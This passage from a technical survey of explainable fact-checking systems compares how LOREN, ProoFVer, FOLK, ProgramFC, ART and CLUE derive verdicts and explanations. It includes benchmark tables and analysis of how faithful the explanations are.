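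The correct phrase labels aren't obvious. One annotator might mark the verb, and another might mark both names, since swapping them also corrects the claim. Marking only "Trump" would be misleading, because replacing that name alone cannot make the claim true. A culprit score for such claims would depend on the annotators' convention as much as on the system.

LOREN has a similar problem with negation because it does not extract "not" as a phrase. If a claim is false because of "did not", LOREN can mark only a neighbouring word.

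Chen and colleagues recognise that the choice of unit matters and suggest dependency arcs as an alternative to phrases. An arc is a grammatical link between two words, such as the one that makes "Trump" the subject of "defeated". In the reversed claim, that link is false, so a system that labelled arcs could mark the exact error. But a reader would need to know some grammar to understand the explanation.

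### How Chen and colleagues describe earlier systems

Chen and colleagues present LOREN as an advance on three earlier kinds of explanation. They correctly describe e-FEVER as using GPT-3 to summarise evidence, but they probably swapped the citations for the other two kinds. They cite Quin+ for showing attention weights and CICD for picking relevant sentences. However, Quin+ highlights selected sentences and displays no attention weights, while the CICD paper highlights words that the model captured through attention. Exchanging the citations would make both descriptions roughly right.

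Their broader criticism is that such systems mostly show what a result is based on, while an interpretable model would output its reasons along with the result. This is unfair to Quin+, whose verdict follows from the labels on the sentences it shows. Nobody has shown that LOREN's claim verdicts follow from its phrase verdicts in the same way. LOREN's advantage over Quin+ is that it locates the error and proposes a correction.

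### From finding errors to correcting them

A system that proposes a replacement for each phrase could also rewrite the claim. Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, defined this as a separate task and proposed it as an explainable alternative to giving only a verdict. The new claim must be intelligible, be supported by the evidence, and correct the original error. For "France is in South America", the rewrite "France is a republic" would meet the first two requirements but not the third.

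Their system hides some words of the claim, and the language model T5 fills the gaps using retrieved evidence. T5 learns by restoring hidden words in existing claims, so training needs no examples of corrections. The hard part is choosing which words to hide. One method uses LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's verdict. A much simpler method hides every word that does not appear in the evidence.

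People judged 200 outputs from each system. T5 was trained on randomly hidden words in the first two rows of the table and on reference corrections in the other two.

| System | Evidence | Supported (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide words missing from the evidence | Retrieved | 57.9 | 40.0 |
| Hide words chosen by LIME | Retrieved | 42.2 | 24.0 |
| Trained on corrections | Retrieved | 64.7 | 48.9 |
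| Trained on corrections | Chosen by annotators | 88.9 | 68.9 |

The simple method did much better than LIME. One possible reason is that the words a classifier relies on may not be the false ones, as when it refutes a claim because of "did not". LIME also tended to hide too many words. In 32% of claims it hid four in a row, which left T5 little information about the claim's subject. T5 rewrote one claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign as a statement about her date of birth.

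The system also made the opposite mistake and left the error visible. For the claim that the film *Ghost* came out in 1994, it hid almost everything except the year. T5 then could not write a true sentence, although the evidence gave the year as 1990. LOREN avoids this problem by blanking out each phrase in turn, so one of its questions always hides the year. It still has to pick the right phrase to replace, and Chen and colleagues left the quality of complete corrections to future work.

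*Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) raises two objections to this set-up. A model may get credit for a correct answer it supplied from memory, even when the retrieved evidence does not contain it. The data also require systems to change claims that were already true. The second objection applies mainly to the automatic scores, which compare each output with the original Wikipedia fact, because Thorne and Vlachos's human raters could answer that no correction was needed. The 2023 paper's version of the task supplies evidence known to settle the claim and asks systems to leave true claims unchanged.

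### LOREN's method for photographs and captions

*Interpretable Multimodal Out-of-context Detection with Soft Logic Regularization* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies LOREN's method to genuine photographs with misleading captions. Its system, LOGRAN, splits the caption into phrases and checks each against the image. It uses two labels, "pristine" and "falsified", and a caption counts as falsified if at least one phrase does. The training loss has the same two parts as LOREN's.

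On NewsCLIPpings, a dataset of matched and mismatched news photographs, LOGRAN raised the accuracy of CLIP, a network that compares images with text, from 67.27% to 70.51%. The largest gain, nearly five points, was on mismatches involving people. With another network, VisualBERT, accuracy rose from 61.32% to 63.18%. The task remains hard, since always giving the same answer would score about 50%. Ma and colleagues did not vary the weight on the rules, so the gains may come from LOGRAN's extra layers and training rather than from the rules.

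There is less evidence for LOGRAN's explanations than for LOREN's. Ma and colleagues show examples, such as a caption in which LOGRAN marks "Brazilian and Colombian boxers" as the phrase at fault, but they did not label phrases by hand or measure agreement. In their slides, they claim only "some level of interpretability".

Dropping the third label, "not enough information", also leaves LOGRAN without a correct label for some phrases. One caption in the paper states that handball players fought for the ball "on Sunday". A photograph can seldom confirm the day of the week, but LOGRAN must still label the phrase "pristine" or "falsified".

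### Marking false spans in text by language models

Most recent work on locating errors deals with text written by language models. The task is to mark the spans in a model's answer or summary that a given document contradicts or does not support. This combines LOREN's "refuted" and "not enough information" into one category. Unlike Chen and colleagues, researchers in this area have training data in which people have marked the errors. RAGTruth, the most common dataset, has about 15,000 marked training examples and 2,700 test examples.

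The usual score is character-level F1. If the false part of the election claim is "won" (3 characters) and a system marks "won the 2020 election" (21 characters), recall is 1 but precision is 3/21. F1 is then only 0.25, although the system found the error.

In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used this score as the reward to train a four-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. When the model does badly on a training example, a larger model may generate a hint that identifies a faulty step in its reasoning and includes a guiding question, but doesn't reveal the answer. The small model then tries again. The larger model is used only during training. The table compares the small model with LettuceDetect, which labels each token; RL4HS, an earlier reinforcement-learning method; and two OpenAI models that received only instructions.

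| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| o3 | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |

Without the larger model's hints, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 60.2. SOPO's F1 was 84.8 for deciding whether a response contains any error, but 63.3 for locating the error. The 63.3 is not comparable with LOREN's 74.3 because LOREN chose among a few phrases in a short claim known to be false, while SOPO had to mark exact characters in responses that are often over a hundred words long and may contain no error.

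GPT-5's low precision may be partly due to missing annotations in RAGTruth. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the dataset's annotators missed many errors, and supplies new annotations. When a system marks an error the annotators missed, its measured precision falls. A system trained on the same annotators' work learns to miss similar errors, so it is penalized less.

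*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested how well such detectors work on other data by combining six datasets covering six tasks, including summaries, biographies and translations. A version of Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth had the best average F1, 0.518. It scored 0.865 on RAGTruth's own questions but only 0.327 on FAVABench, another set of questions. GPT-5-mini, given instructions but no special training, averaged 0.498 and varied least between tasks. Huang and Lane average the scores of individual responses, many of which contain no errors, so their figures are not comparable with SOPO's.

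Huang and Lane also examined what GPT-5-mini missed. Its marks overlapped with 74.9% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked, so much of its low score came from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. GPT-5.4 classified the spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely and attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes. That share is only a rough guide, because Huang and Lane did not have experts check it.

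A marked span shows where the error is, but not what the source document contains instead. Yamada and Arase (2026) provide both in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*. They hide words in the generated text and train a network to predict them from the source, much as LOREN hides a phrase and uses BART to restore it. Words that the network cannot predict with confidence are likely errors. The same calculation links words in the output to the relevant parts of the source, so a reader can compare the two passages. Human raters judged the links to be good.

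## Verdicts computed from explicit reasoning steps in ProoFVer and FOLK

LOREN's final verdict comes from a neural network that can produce it without using the phrase verdicts. In *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021), a neural network instead generates a proof, a list of steps that each compare one part of the claim with one part of the evidence, and a small set of fixed rules computes the verdict from those steps alone. Krishna and colleagues therefore call the proofs faithful "by construction".

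### The relations of natural logic

ProoFVer writes its proofs in natural logic, which draws inferences from ordinary sentences without translating them into formulas. Each step pairs a span of text from the claim with a span from the evidence and assigns the pair one relation.

The definitions of the relations use sets. "Novel" stands for the set of all novels and "short story" for the set of all short stories. The two sets share no members, so evidence that a book is a novel rules out its being a short story. The last column of the table gives the verdict after each relation if the verdict before it was "supported".

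| Relation | What it means | Claim span | Evidence span | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The sets are the same | Kafka | Franz Kafka | supported |
| Forward entailment | The evidence's set lies inside the claim's | a soccer team | a professional association football club | supported |
| Reverse entailment | The claim's set lies inside the evidence's | in Los Angeles | in California | not enough information |
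| Negation | The sets do not overlap and together include everything | a short story | not a short story | refuted |
| Alternation | The sets do not overlap but leave some things out | a short story | a novel | refuted |
| Independence | None of the above | feeds | attracting | not enough information |

Natural logic has a seventh relation, cover, for sets that overlap and together include everything, such as "not a novel" and "fiction". It is rare, and ProoFVer treats it as independence.

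### From relations to a verdict

The rules form a finite automaton, a procedure that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to what it reads. ProoFVer's automaton has three states, one for each verdict. It starts in "supported" and reads the relations from left to right. Its last state is the verdict.

One of Krishna and colleagues' examples is a claim that something is a short story when, according to the evidence, it is a novel. The table works through a similar, invented claim that *The Trial* is a short story by Kafka.

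| Claim span | Evidence span | Relation | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | supported |
| The Trial | The Trial | equivalence | supported |
| is a short story | is a novel | alternation | refuted |
| by Kafka | by Franz Kafka | equivalence | refuted |

The alternation moves the automaton to "refuted", and the equivalence after it leaves that state unchanged. Replacing each claim span with its evidence span turns the claim into "The Trial is a novel by Franz Kafka". The proof therefore locates the false phrase and gives a correction, as LOREN's local premises do.

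The automaton differs from LOREN's rules when a claim contains more than one conflict. A second negation takes it from "refuted" back to "supported", because denying a denial restores the original statement. A second alternation takes it to "not enough information", because if one statement excludes a second and the second excludes a third, nothing follows about how the first and third are related. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) points out that no relation leads out of "not enough information", so a single pair of spans that are independent of each other is enough to make that the final verdict.

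These rules can handle double negatives, which LOREN's cannot, but they also cause errors that LOREN's would avoid. One FEVER claim gives the dates of North Vietnam as 1934 to 1940, and the evidence gives 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer found an alternation for each year, which together produced "not enough information", although both dates are wrong. Another claim is that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, when it is both. ProoFVer assigned two negations, which cancelled out, and returned "supported". Under LOREN's rules, a single refuted phrase is enough to refute a claim, so both verdicts would have been correct.

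### Training proofs that fit the label

BART generates ProoFVer's proofs. It must copy the claim spans in order and take the evidence spans from the retrieved sentences, so a proof cannot contain made-up evidence. One proof can use several sentences, which helps with claims like the one about the Rodney King riots. ProoFVer gave the correct verdict for 67.45% of the development claims that need more than one sentence, compared with 60.1% for a version that generated a separate proof for each sentence and took a majority vote.

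FEVER contains no proofs for BART to learn from, so Krishna and colleagues generated them for its 145,449 training claims:

1. Software split each claim into spans and matched each span with the most similar one in the evidence.
2. Hand-written rules and existing databases supplied as many relations as they could. For example, Wikidata, a database of structured facts, places the films *Rashomon* and *Inception* in the same category, so the rules count them as alternatives.
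3. Where a relation was still missing, the researchers considered every possibility and discarded those that would lead the automaton to a verdict other than FEVER's label. This left two candidate proofs for about 94% of claims.
4. They chose between the candidates using the FEVER annotators' records of how they had altered each Wikipedia sentence, such as by negating it or making it more specific.

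In the fourth step, using the records instead of choosing arbitrarily between the remaining candidates raised ProoFVer's accuracy on the development set from 58.29% to 80.23%. Both sets of training proofs led to the correct verdicts, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the steps leading to it are right.

Few datasets record how annotators altered each claim, so Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the alterations. ProoFVer's accuracy was 64.65% when the classifier was trained on 1,800 claims and 78.61% when it was trained on 60,000.

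### Accuracy and altered evidence

On FEVER's test set, ProoFVer gave the correct verdict for 79.25% of claims and had a FEVER score of 74.37%. With the same retrieval method, LOREN reached 76.42% and 72.93%, but it was trained without the databases and annotators' records used to train ProoFVer. With a better retrieval method, ProoFVer reached 79.47% and 76.82%, then the highest accuracy in the FEVER rankings. An ordinary classifier with that retrieval method scored 79.16% and 76.78%, so writing proofs did not reduce accuracy and improved it only slightly.

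The difference was much larger on the Symmetric test set, where a claim's wording alone does not help predict the verdict. The table compares ProoFVer with two classifiers, KGAT and CorefBERT. CorefBERT is a version of KGAT built on a stronger language model. All three were given the annotators' evidence on FEVER. "Further training" used a separate part of the Symmetric data.

| System | FEVER | Symmetric | FEVER after further training | Symmetric after further training |
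|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 89.07 | 81.70 | 86.41 | 85.88 |
| CorefBERT | 88.26 | 68.49 | 78.79 | 85.45 |
| KGAT | 86.02 | 65.73 | 76.67 | 84.94 |

Before further training, ProoFVer led by 13 points on the Symmetric set. Afterwards, all three systems scored within a point of one another on that set, but the classifiers had lost more than nine points on FEVER, compared with less than three for ProoFVer.

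ProoFVer's lead over KGAT and CorefBERT fits the argument that deriving verdicts from explanations protects against shortcuts. But ALBERT, which produces no explanation, also scored about 81% on the Symmetric set after training on FEVER alone, so proofs are not needed for this level of robustness.

Krishna and colleagues also measured how often extra evidence changed a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" when the system already had enough. This happened for 6.21% of claims with ProoFVer, 10.27% with CorefBERT and 12.35% with KGAT.

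To compare ProoFVer's explanations with attention weights, the researchers took 300 claims for which the annotators' records show which words were changed. They scored how well each system's highlighted evidence matched those words. ProoFVer's highlights were the evidence spans that its proof did not mark as equivalent to the claim, and their F1 score was 93.28. The highest-weighted words in CorefBERT scored 87.61, even though the researchers chose the number of words that gave it the best score on each claim. But the comparison favours ProoFVer because, unlike CorefBERT, it was trained on proofs built with the same kind of records.

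In another test, people unfamiliar with natural logic tried to predict ProoFVer's verdict. They were right 81.67% of the time when they saw its proof, with the relations in plain English, and 69.44% of the time when they saw only the retrieved evidence. The proofs evidently make the verdict easier to predict, but people could predict it just as easily from a false proof.

### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

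If the alternation in the proof about *The Trial* became an equivalence, the verdict would have to become "supported". LOREN does not guarantee such a change. A reader can also use a proof to find a mistake. For the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" is "mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh, ProoFVer matched "mistakenly attributed" with "is a single by" and marked it as entailed. The verdict, "supported", is wrong, and the proof shows that ProoFVer missed the effect of "mistakenly".

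The guarantee covers only the path from the relations to the verdict. BART predicts the relations, and its predictions are as opaque as any classifier's. Its input includes the whole claim, with any give-away phrase, and the researchers trained it on proofs selected partly because they ended in the correct label. It could therefore learn to write "negation" beside "did not" regardless of the evidence.

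Aly and colleagues found signs of this when they compared ProoFVer with QA-NatVer, their own natural logic system. For 20 claims on which the two systems gave the same verdict, three people judged whether each relation in the proofs was correct. The judges accepted 87.8% of QA-NatVer's relations but only 63.4% of ProoFVer's, although ProoFVer's verdicts on FEVER are more accurate overall.

ProoFVer made some elementary mistakes, such as failing to choose equivalence in 16.3% of cases where the claim span and evidence span were identical. In most of those failures, it chose independence. Aly and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts from its automatically generated proofs, but they did not test this by altering the network or its input, and 20 claims is a small sample. Still, many of ProoFVer's correct verdicts seem to rest on false steps, even though its proofs are faithful in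 Krishna and colleagues' sense.

### Natural logic with less training

QA-NatVer learns from a few dozen claims with hand-written proofs. For each pair of spans, it asks a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether "was born" is a paraphrase of "Born". With 32 training claims, it reached 64.0% accuracy on FEVER, or 70.3% with the larger language model Flan-T5. ProoFVer and LOREN, trained on the same 32 claims, scored about 36%, only slightly above chance. On the Symmetric test set, the Flan-T5 version scored 85.8%, compared with 82.1% for the fully trained ProoFVer.

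Because a claim can be split into spans in several ways, QA-NatVer has to choose among possible proofs. It picks the one with the highest total of two scores:

score = average probability of the relations + probability of the verdict

For the second score, the language model uses the whole claim and all the evidence to estimate the probability of the proof's verdict. Suppose one proof has relations with an average probability of 0.85 and ends in "supported", and another has an average of 0.75 and ends in "refuted". If the model gives the two verdicts probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, the scores add up to 1.05 for the first proof and 1.45 for the second, so QA-NatVer selects the second.

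In that case, QA-NatVer has chosen a proof with less probable steps because it leads to the verdict that the model already favoured. Removing the second score lowers accuracy from 64.0% to 60.3%. But using it lets a direct judgement of the whole claim, and any shortcut behind that judgement, influence which explanation the reader sees.

Strong and colleagues' Zero-NatVer needs no training on fact verification. It uses Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and it too relies on a judgement that isn't in the proof. Their example is the claim that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, with evidence dating the books to 1837 and 1836. The words "was published before" are hard to compare with two dates without knowing which date belongs to which book. So when Llama matches the spans, it also writes a short comment based on the whole claim and all the evidence. If Llama comments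 that the evidence refutes the span, Zero-NatVer rules out equivalence and forward entailment. The questions that follow cover only the remaining relations.

Removing these comments lowered Zero-NatVer's average accuracy across four English datasets by 6.78 points. The comments therefore affect its verdicts, but Strong and colleagues do not include them in the proof.

Asking Llama directly for a verdict was more accurate than Zero-NatVer on two of the four datasets and less accurate on the other two. Direct questions averaged 62.7% and Zero-NatVer averaged 59.9%. Strong and colleagues suggest the direct scores may be too high because Llama may have seen some of the datasets in training.

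### Predicates and questions in FOLK

Natural logic compares words that are already in the claim with words in the evidence. Some claims require a fact that the claim does not name, such as who directed a film. Wang and Shu (2023), in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to work out which facts to look up. Their system, FOLK, checks a claim in three steps:

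1. GPT-3.5 rewrites the claim as a list of predicates, short statements in a logical notation, and writes questions to check them. "Donald Trump won the 2020 election" might become Won(Donald Trump, the 2020 election).
2. A Google search answers each question, and FOLK keeps the top result.
3. GPT-3.5 marks each predicate as true or false, joins them with "and", and writes a verdict and a paragraph of explanation.

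One claim was that Lubabalo Kondlo won a silver medal at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, an event inaugurated in Beijing in July 2011. FOLK marked the predicate about the medal as true and the one about the inauguration as false, because the search result gave the date as December 2011. It correctly returned the verdict "not supported", but its written explanation gives the date as December 2012. The reasoning steps don't contain this mistake, so GPT-3.5 introduced it when writing the explanation.

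No code evaluates FOLK's program-like notation. GPT-3.5 writes the value of the whole expression and then the verdict as ordinary text, so it could mark a predicate false and still call the claim supported.

One example in the prompt leaves part of a claim unchecked. The claim is that Werner Gunter Jaffé Fellner was born in Frankfurt, that Frankfurt is in the state of Hesse, and that it is the fifth-largest city in Germany. The predicates cover his birthplace and the state but not the city's rank. The sample answer still labels the claim as supported, and its explanation repeats that Frankfurt is the fifth-largest city.

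### Running a program in ProgramFC

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, do let code produce the verdict. In their system, ProgramFC, the language model Codex writes a short program that can call three functions. One answers a question, one checks a simple statement, and one combines results with "and", "or" and "not". For the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program is:

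1. Check "James Cameron was born in Canada" and store the result as fact 1.
2. Ask who directed *Interstellar* and store the answer.
3. Put the answer into "___ was born in Canada", check that statement and store the result as fact 2.
4. Return "fact 1 and fact 2".

An interpreter runs the steps in order. The second step returns Christopher Nolan, so the third checks whether he was born in Canada. If either fact is false, the interpreter must return "false". Running the steps in order also helps with retrieval, because the program needs Nolan's name before it can search for his birthplace.

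A neural network, Flan-T5, still makes the individual checks, and it could use shortcuts on the simple statements. ProgramFC's most accurate version also runs five programs for each claim and takes a majority vote, so a reader would have to follow up to five programs to understand one verdict.

Wang and Shu compared FOLK with ProgramFC and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which GPT-3.5 reasons step by step without predicates. They tested the methods on HoVer, whose claims require facts from two to four Wikipedia articles; FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER whose evidence includes tables; and SciFact-Open, which contains scientific claims. The scores are macro-F1.

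| Claims | FOLK | ProgramFC | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, two articles | 66.26 | 71.00 | 53.98 |
| HoVer, three articles | 54.80 | 51.04 | 46.57 |
| HoVer, four articles | 60.35 | 52.92 | 47.99 |
| FEVEROUS, numbers | 59.49 | 54.78 | 49.56 |
| FEVEROUS, several facts | 67.01 | 59.84 | 60.90 |
| FEVEROUS, text and tables | 63.42 | 51.69 | 61.76 |
| SciFact-Open | 67.59 | – | 63.39 |

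These results are mainly of historical interest because all the models are long out of date. Wang and Shu also sampled only 100 claims from each dataset to save money, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues measured 59.16 for ProgramFC with one program on all 1,039 of HoVer's four-article claims, almost the same as FOLK's 60.35 on the smaller sample.

In a more informative test of the predicates, Wang and Shu gave the chain-of-thought prompt the answers FOLK had retrieved, so both methods had the same facts. On four-article claims, chain of thought scored 44.57 and FOLK 60.35. The predicates therefore seem to help GPT-3.5 combine facts as well as find them. This is some evidence that they affect the verdict, though changing one predicate's value, as in the test suggested for LOREN, would show it more directly.

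### Who can repair a bad plan

When code produces the verdict, the verdict has to follow from the explanation, but errors in the program are harder to correct. Pan and colleagues examined 300 claims that ProgramFC had got wrong. The program was at fault in 29% of the errors on two-article claims, 38% on three-article claims and 77% on four-article claims. One claim placed the ghost town of Emery near a certain city. The program should have checked whether Emery was near that city, but it first looked up which city was near Emery and then checked whether the two cities were near each other.

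The wording of other claims doesn't show which steps are needed to check them. Checking Pan and colleagues' example, "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. Codex had difficulty writing correct programs for such claims.

An example in FOLK's prompt shows an advantage of having GPT-3.5 decide the verdict instead of computing it with code. For the claim that the journalist Thomas Friedman has won more Pulitzer Prizes than the novelist Colson Whitehead, the example lists two predicates, that Friedman won a Pulitzer and that Whitehead won one. Code that joined them with "and" would return "true" even if Whitehead had won more, because neither predicate compares the two totals. GPT-3.5 has the original claim and the retrieved numbers, so it can still compare the totals and give the right verdict, but the predicates would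 not then be the reason for that verdict. Letting a system depart from its stated reasoning may therefore make its verdicts more accurate, but it makes its explanations less dependable.

### Weighing arguments in ART

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, replace the strict "and" with a formula that weighs arguments for and against a claim. One language model writes the arguments. A second, the judge, rates the strength of each from 0 to 1 and also compares every supporting argument with every opposing one. ART turns the results of these comparisons into a second set of strengths, much as a chess rating reflects wins and losses, and averages the two sets. It then computes

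α = ∏ (1 − strength of each supporting argument) − ∏ (1 − strength of each opposing argument)

The claim starts with a score τ. If α is zero or negative, the final score is τ − α(1 − τ), and if α is positive, it is τ − ατ. A final score above 0.5 means "true".

Suppose the claim starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one opposing argument of strength 0.3. Then α is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, and the score rises to 0.75. If a reader objects to the supporting argument and lowers its strength to 0.2, α becomes 0.1, the score falls to 0.45 and the verdict changes to "false". Wadhwa and colleagues call such verdicts contestable because a reader can dispute one argument and see how that affects the verdict.

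However, ART retrieves no evidence. A language model generates the arguments from memory, and the judge compares how persuasive they are. A false but persuasive argument can therefore win, and the formula will carry the error into the verdict.

ART is also less accurate than simpler methods when the model is strong. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which both wrote and judged the arguments. MedClaim consists of statements made from medical exam questions, StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

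| Dataset | Direct question | Chain of thought | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedClaim | 76.0 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| StrategyQA | 81.0 | 82.4 | 75.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 81.6 | 83.6 | 79.4 |

Smaller models often did better with ART, but mostly because the large Llama model judged their arguments. On StrategyQA, Mistral 7B scored 59.4% when asked directly, 70.0% with ART and the large judge, and 58.4% when it judged its own arguments. The large model scored 81.0% when asked directly, so anyone who can run it as a judge would get more accurate verdicts by asking it for the answer instead.

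### When splitting a claim lowers accuracy

FOLK and ProgramFC both depend on a language model to split claims correctly, a step called claim decomposition. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which decomposition did not reliably improve accuracy. The benefit varied with the length of the text and the strength of the checking model.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain why. It introduces a dataset of real-world claims in which people labelled each part, or sub-claim, and matched it with its own evidence. Decomposition improved verdicts when each sub-claim had its own evidence and a reliable label. With less specific evidence and noisy labels, it could make no difference or make verdicts worse.

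Small chances of error add up across sub-claims, as they do across LOREN's phrases. A system that wrongly refutes 5% of true sub-claims will refute about 19% of true four-part claims if its mistakes are independent. The rarity of false sub-claims makes this worse. In the *Alignment Bottleneck* dataset, 20.3% of claims but only 8.3% of sub-claims are false, so a system has many more chances to reject a true sub-claim than to catch a false one.

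Splitting a claim too little causes the opposite error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports wrong verdicts in which the model left a claim with several parts as one unit, and the system accepted it because the evidence supported some of the parts. The Frankfurt example in FOLK's prompt has a similar result, because a part with no predicate cannot count against the claim.

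Recent models may make few serious mistakes when the text is simple to split. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 randomly chosen decompositions and found problems in 11. Five changed the meaning slightly, and three were not fully split. None of the 120 left out or invented information. Correcting the 11 changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. These results are encouraging for ordinary factual sentences, but HoVer's four-article claims are designed to be harder.

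*VeriTrail* (2025) judges a claim as a whole, which avoids accumulating errors from separate checks of its parts. Given the claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 because it was moving into healthcare, its method separates the purchase from the reason, then gives the model both parts as context for judging the whole claim. This makes the model less likely to overlook the reason, but it returns no separate verdict on it, so a reader who learns that the claim is not fully supported still has to find out which part failed.

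## Conflicting spans and tests of faithfulness in CLUE

LOREN, ProoFVer and FOLK compare a claim with its evidence, but not one piece of evidence with another. Two web pages can contradict each other, and Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* that professional fact-checkers have asked for help reconciling such conflicts. They describe CLUE, a method that makes a language model explain why it is unsure of its verdict by pointing to passages that agree or conflict.

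### From an uncertainty score to an explanation

CLUE takes a claim and two pieces of evidence. It starts by computing how unsure the model is, using the probabilities the model gives to the three verdicts:

u = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

This quantity, called entropy, is zero when the model puts all its probability on one verdict and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three verdicts are equally likely. Here are three invented cases:

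| Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. In one, the model is uncertain between opposite verdicts, perhaps because the evidence conflicts. In the other, it is uncertain between "refuted" and having too little evidence. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the score alone, which is a reason to give them an explanation as well.

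CLUE next looks for pairs of spans that may account for the uncertainty. It finds the attention head in the model's last layer that matters most to the verdict, and takes that head's attention weights between the words of two texts. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked words into spans. CLUE does this for the claim paired with each of the two pieces of evidence, and for the two pieces of evidence paired with each other. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labels each pair of spans "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated".

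Finally, CLUE puts the three most important pairs and their labels into a prompt with three worked examples. The model writes its verdict and then explains how the pairs affect its certainty.

A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weight on every word outside the chosen spans by 0.01, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. Spans that had 0.30 of a head's attention would then have 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01), or about 0.98. To choose the heads, Sun and colleagues switched them off one at a time on 300 examples and kept those whose removal changed the uncertainty score most.

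Steering is already active when the model writes its verdict. If steering changes the probabilities of the three verdicts, the explanation comes from a slightly different model than the one whose uncertainty CLUE measured at the start.

### Who said it, Churchill or Cole

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later experiment using CLUE's method, gives a complete example. The claim is that Winston Churchill said a pessimist sees the difficulty in every opportunity, while an optimist sees the opportunity in every difficulty. One piece of evidence attributes the remark to the Rev. F. W. Cole, president of the Cardiff Free Church Council, and the other attributes it to Churchill.

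| Texts compared | Spans | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and evidence 1 | "Winston Churchill once stated" and "says the Rev. F. W. Cole" | disagree |
| Claim and evidence 2 | "Winston Churchill once stated" and "Winston Churchill's quote" | agree |
| Evidence 1 and evidence 2 | "Rev. F. W. Cole" and "Winston Churchill" | disagree |

The verdict in the example is "false". A reader of an explanation built from these pairs would learn that the verdict is uncertain because one source credits Cole and the other credits Churchill, and would know to check which attribution is older. Warren and colleagues put the example in the prompt to show the model what to write, so it illustrates the intended output rather than a model's actual output.

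"Disagree" is a looser label than "refuted". Under FEVER's guideline, the evidence about Cole would not refute the claim, because both men could have made the remark, just as Shakira could hold two citizenships.

For this claim, LOREN would generate a question about who made the remark, get one or more names from BART, and give the phrase "Winston Churchill" a single verdict. A reader who saw "refuted, evidence gives Cole" would not learn that another source attributes the remark to Churchill. CLUE shows this disagreement between sources, but it does not give a verdict on each phrase or propose a corrected claim. It explains the model's uncertainty, and a model can be uncertain about a claim that is entirely true.

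Conflict is also only one source of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues mention others that CLUE does not cover: too little evidence, gaps in the model's stored knowledge, and evidence that contradicts that knowledge. In the third row of the uncertainty table, there may be no conflict, but CLUE would still prompt the model to write about three pairs of spans.

### How closely the explanations follow the uncertainty

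Sun and colleagues tested CLUE with Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, language models of 9 to 14 billion parameters. They used 600 claims from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims with short extracts from scientific abstracts, and 600 from DRUID, which pairs claims from fact-checking websites with longer texts from the web. For the baseline, they prompted the model to find the three most influential pairs of spans by itself and explain how they affected its certainty.

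To measure faithfulness, they inserted a random adjective or noun into the input and recorded how much the uncertainty score changed, in either direction. They also recorded whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. If explanations reflect the model's uncertainty, they should mention the words that changed it and leave out those that didn't. The measure, called Entropy-CCT, is the correlation between the two:

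r = (average change when mentioned − average change when not) / s × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)²)

Here s is the standard deviation of all the changes, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases with and without a mention. Suppose four inserted words change the uncertainty by 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and the explanations mention only the first two. The average change is 0.25 for the mentioned words and 0.05 for the others, s is 0.106, and r is 0.94. An explanation that mentioned words at random would score about zero.

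The actual scores were much lower:

| Model and dataset | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
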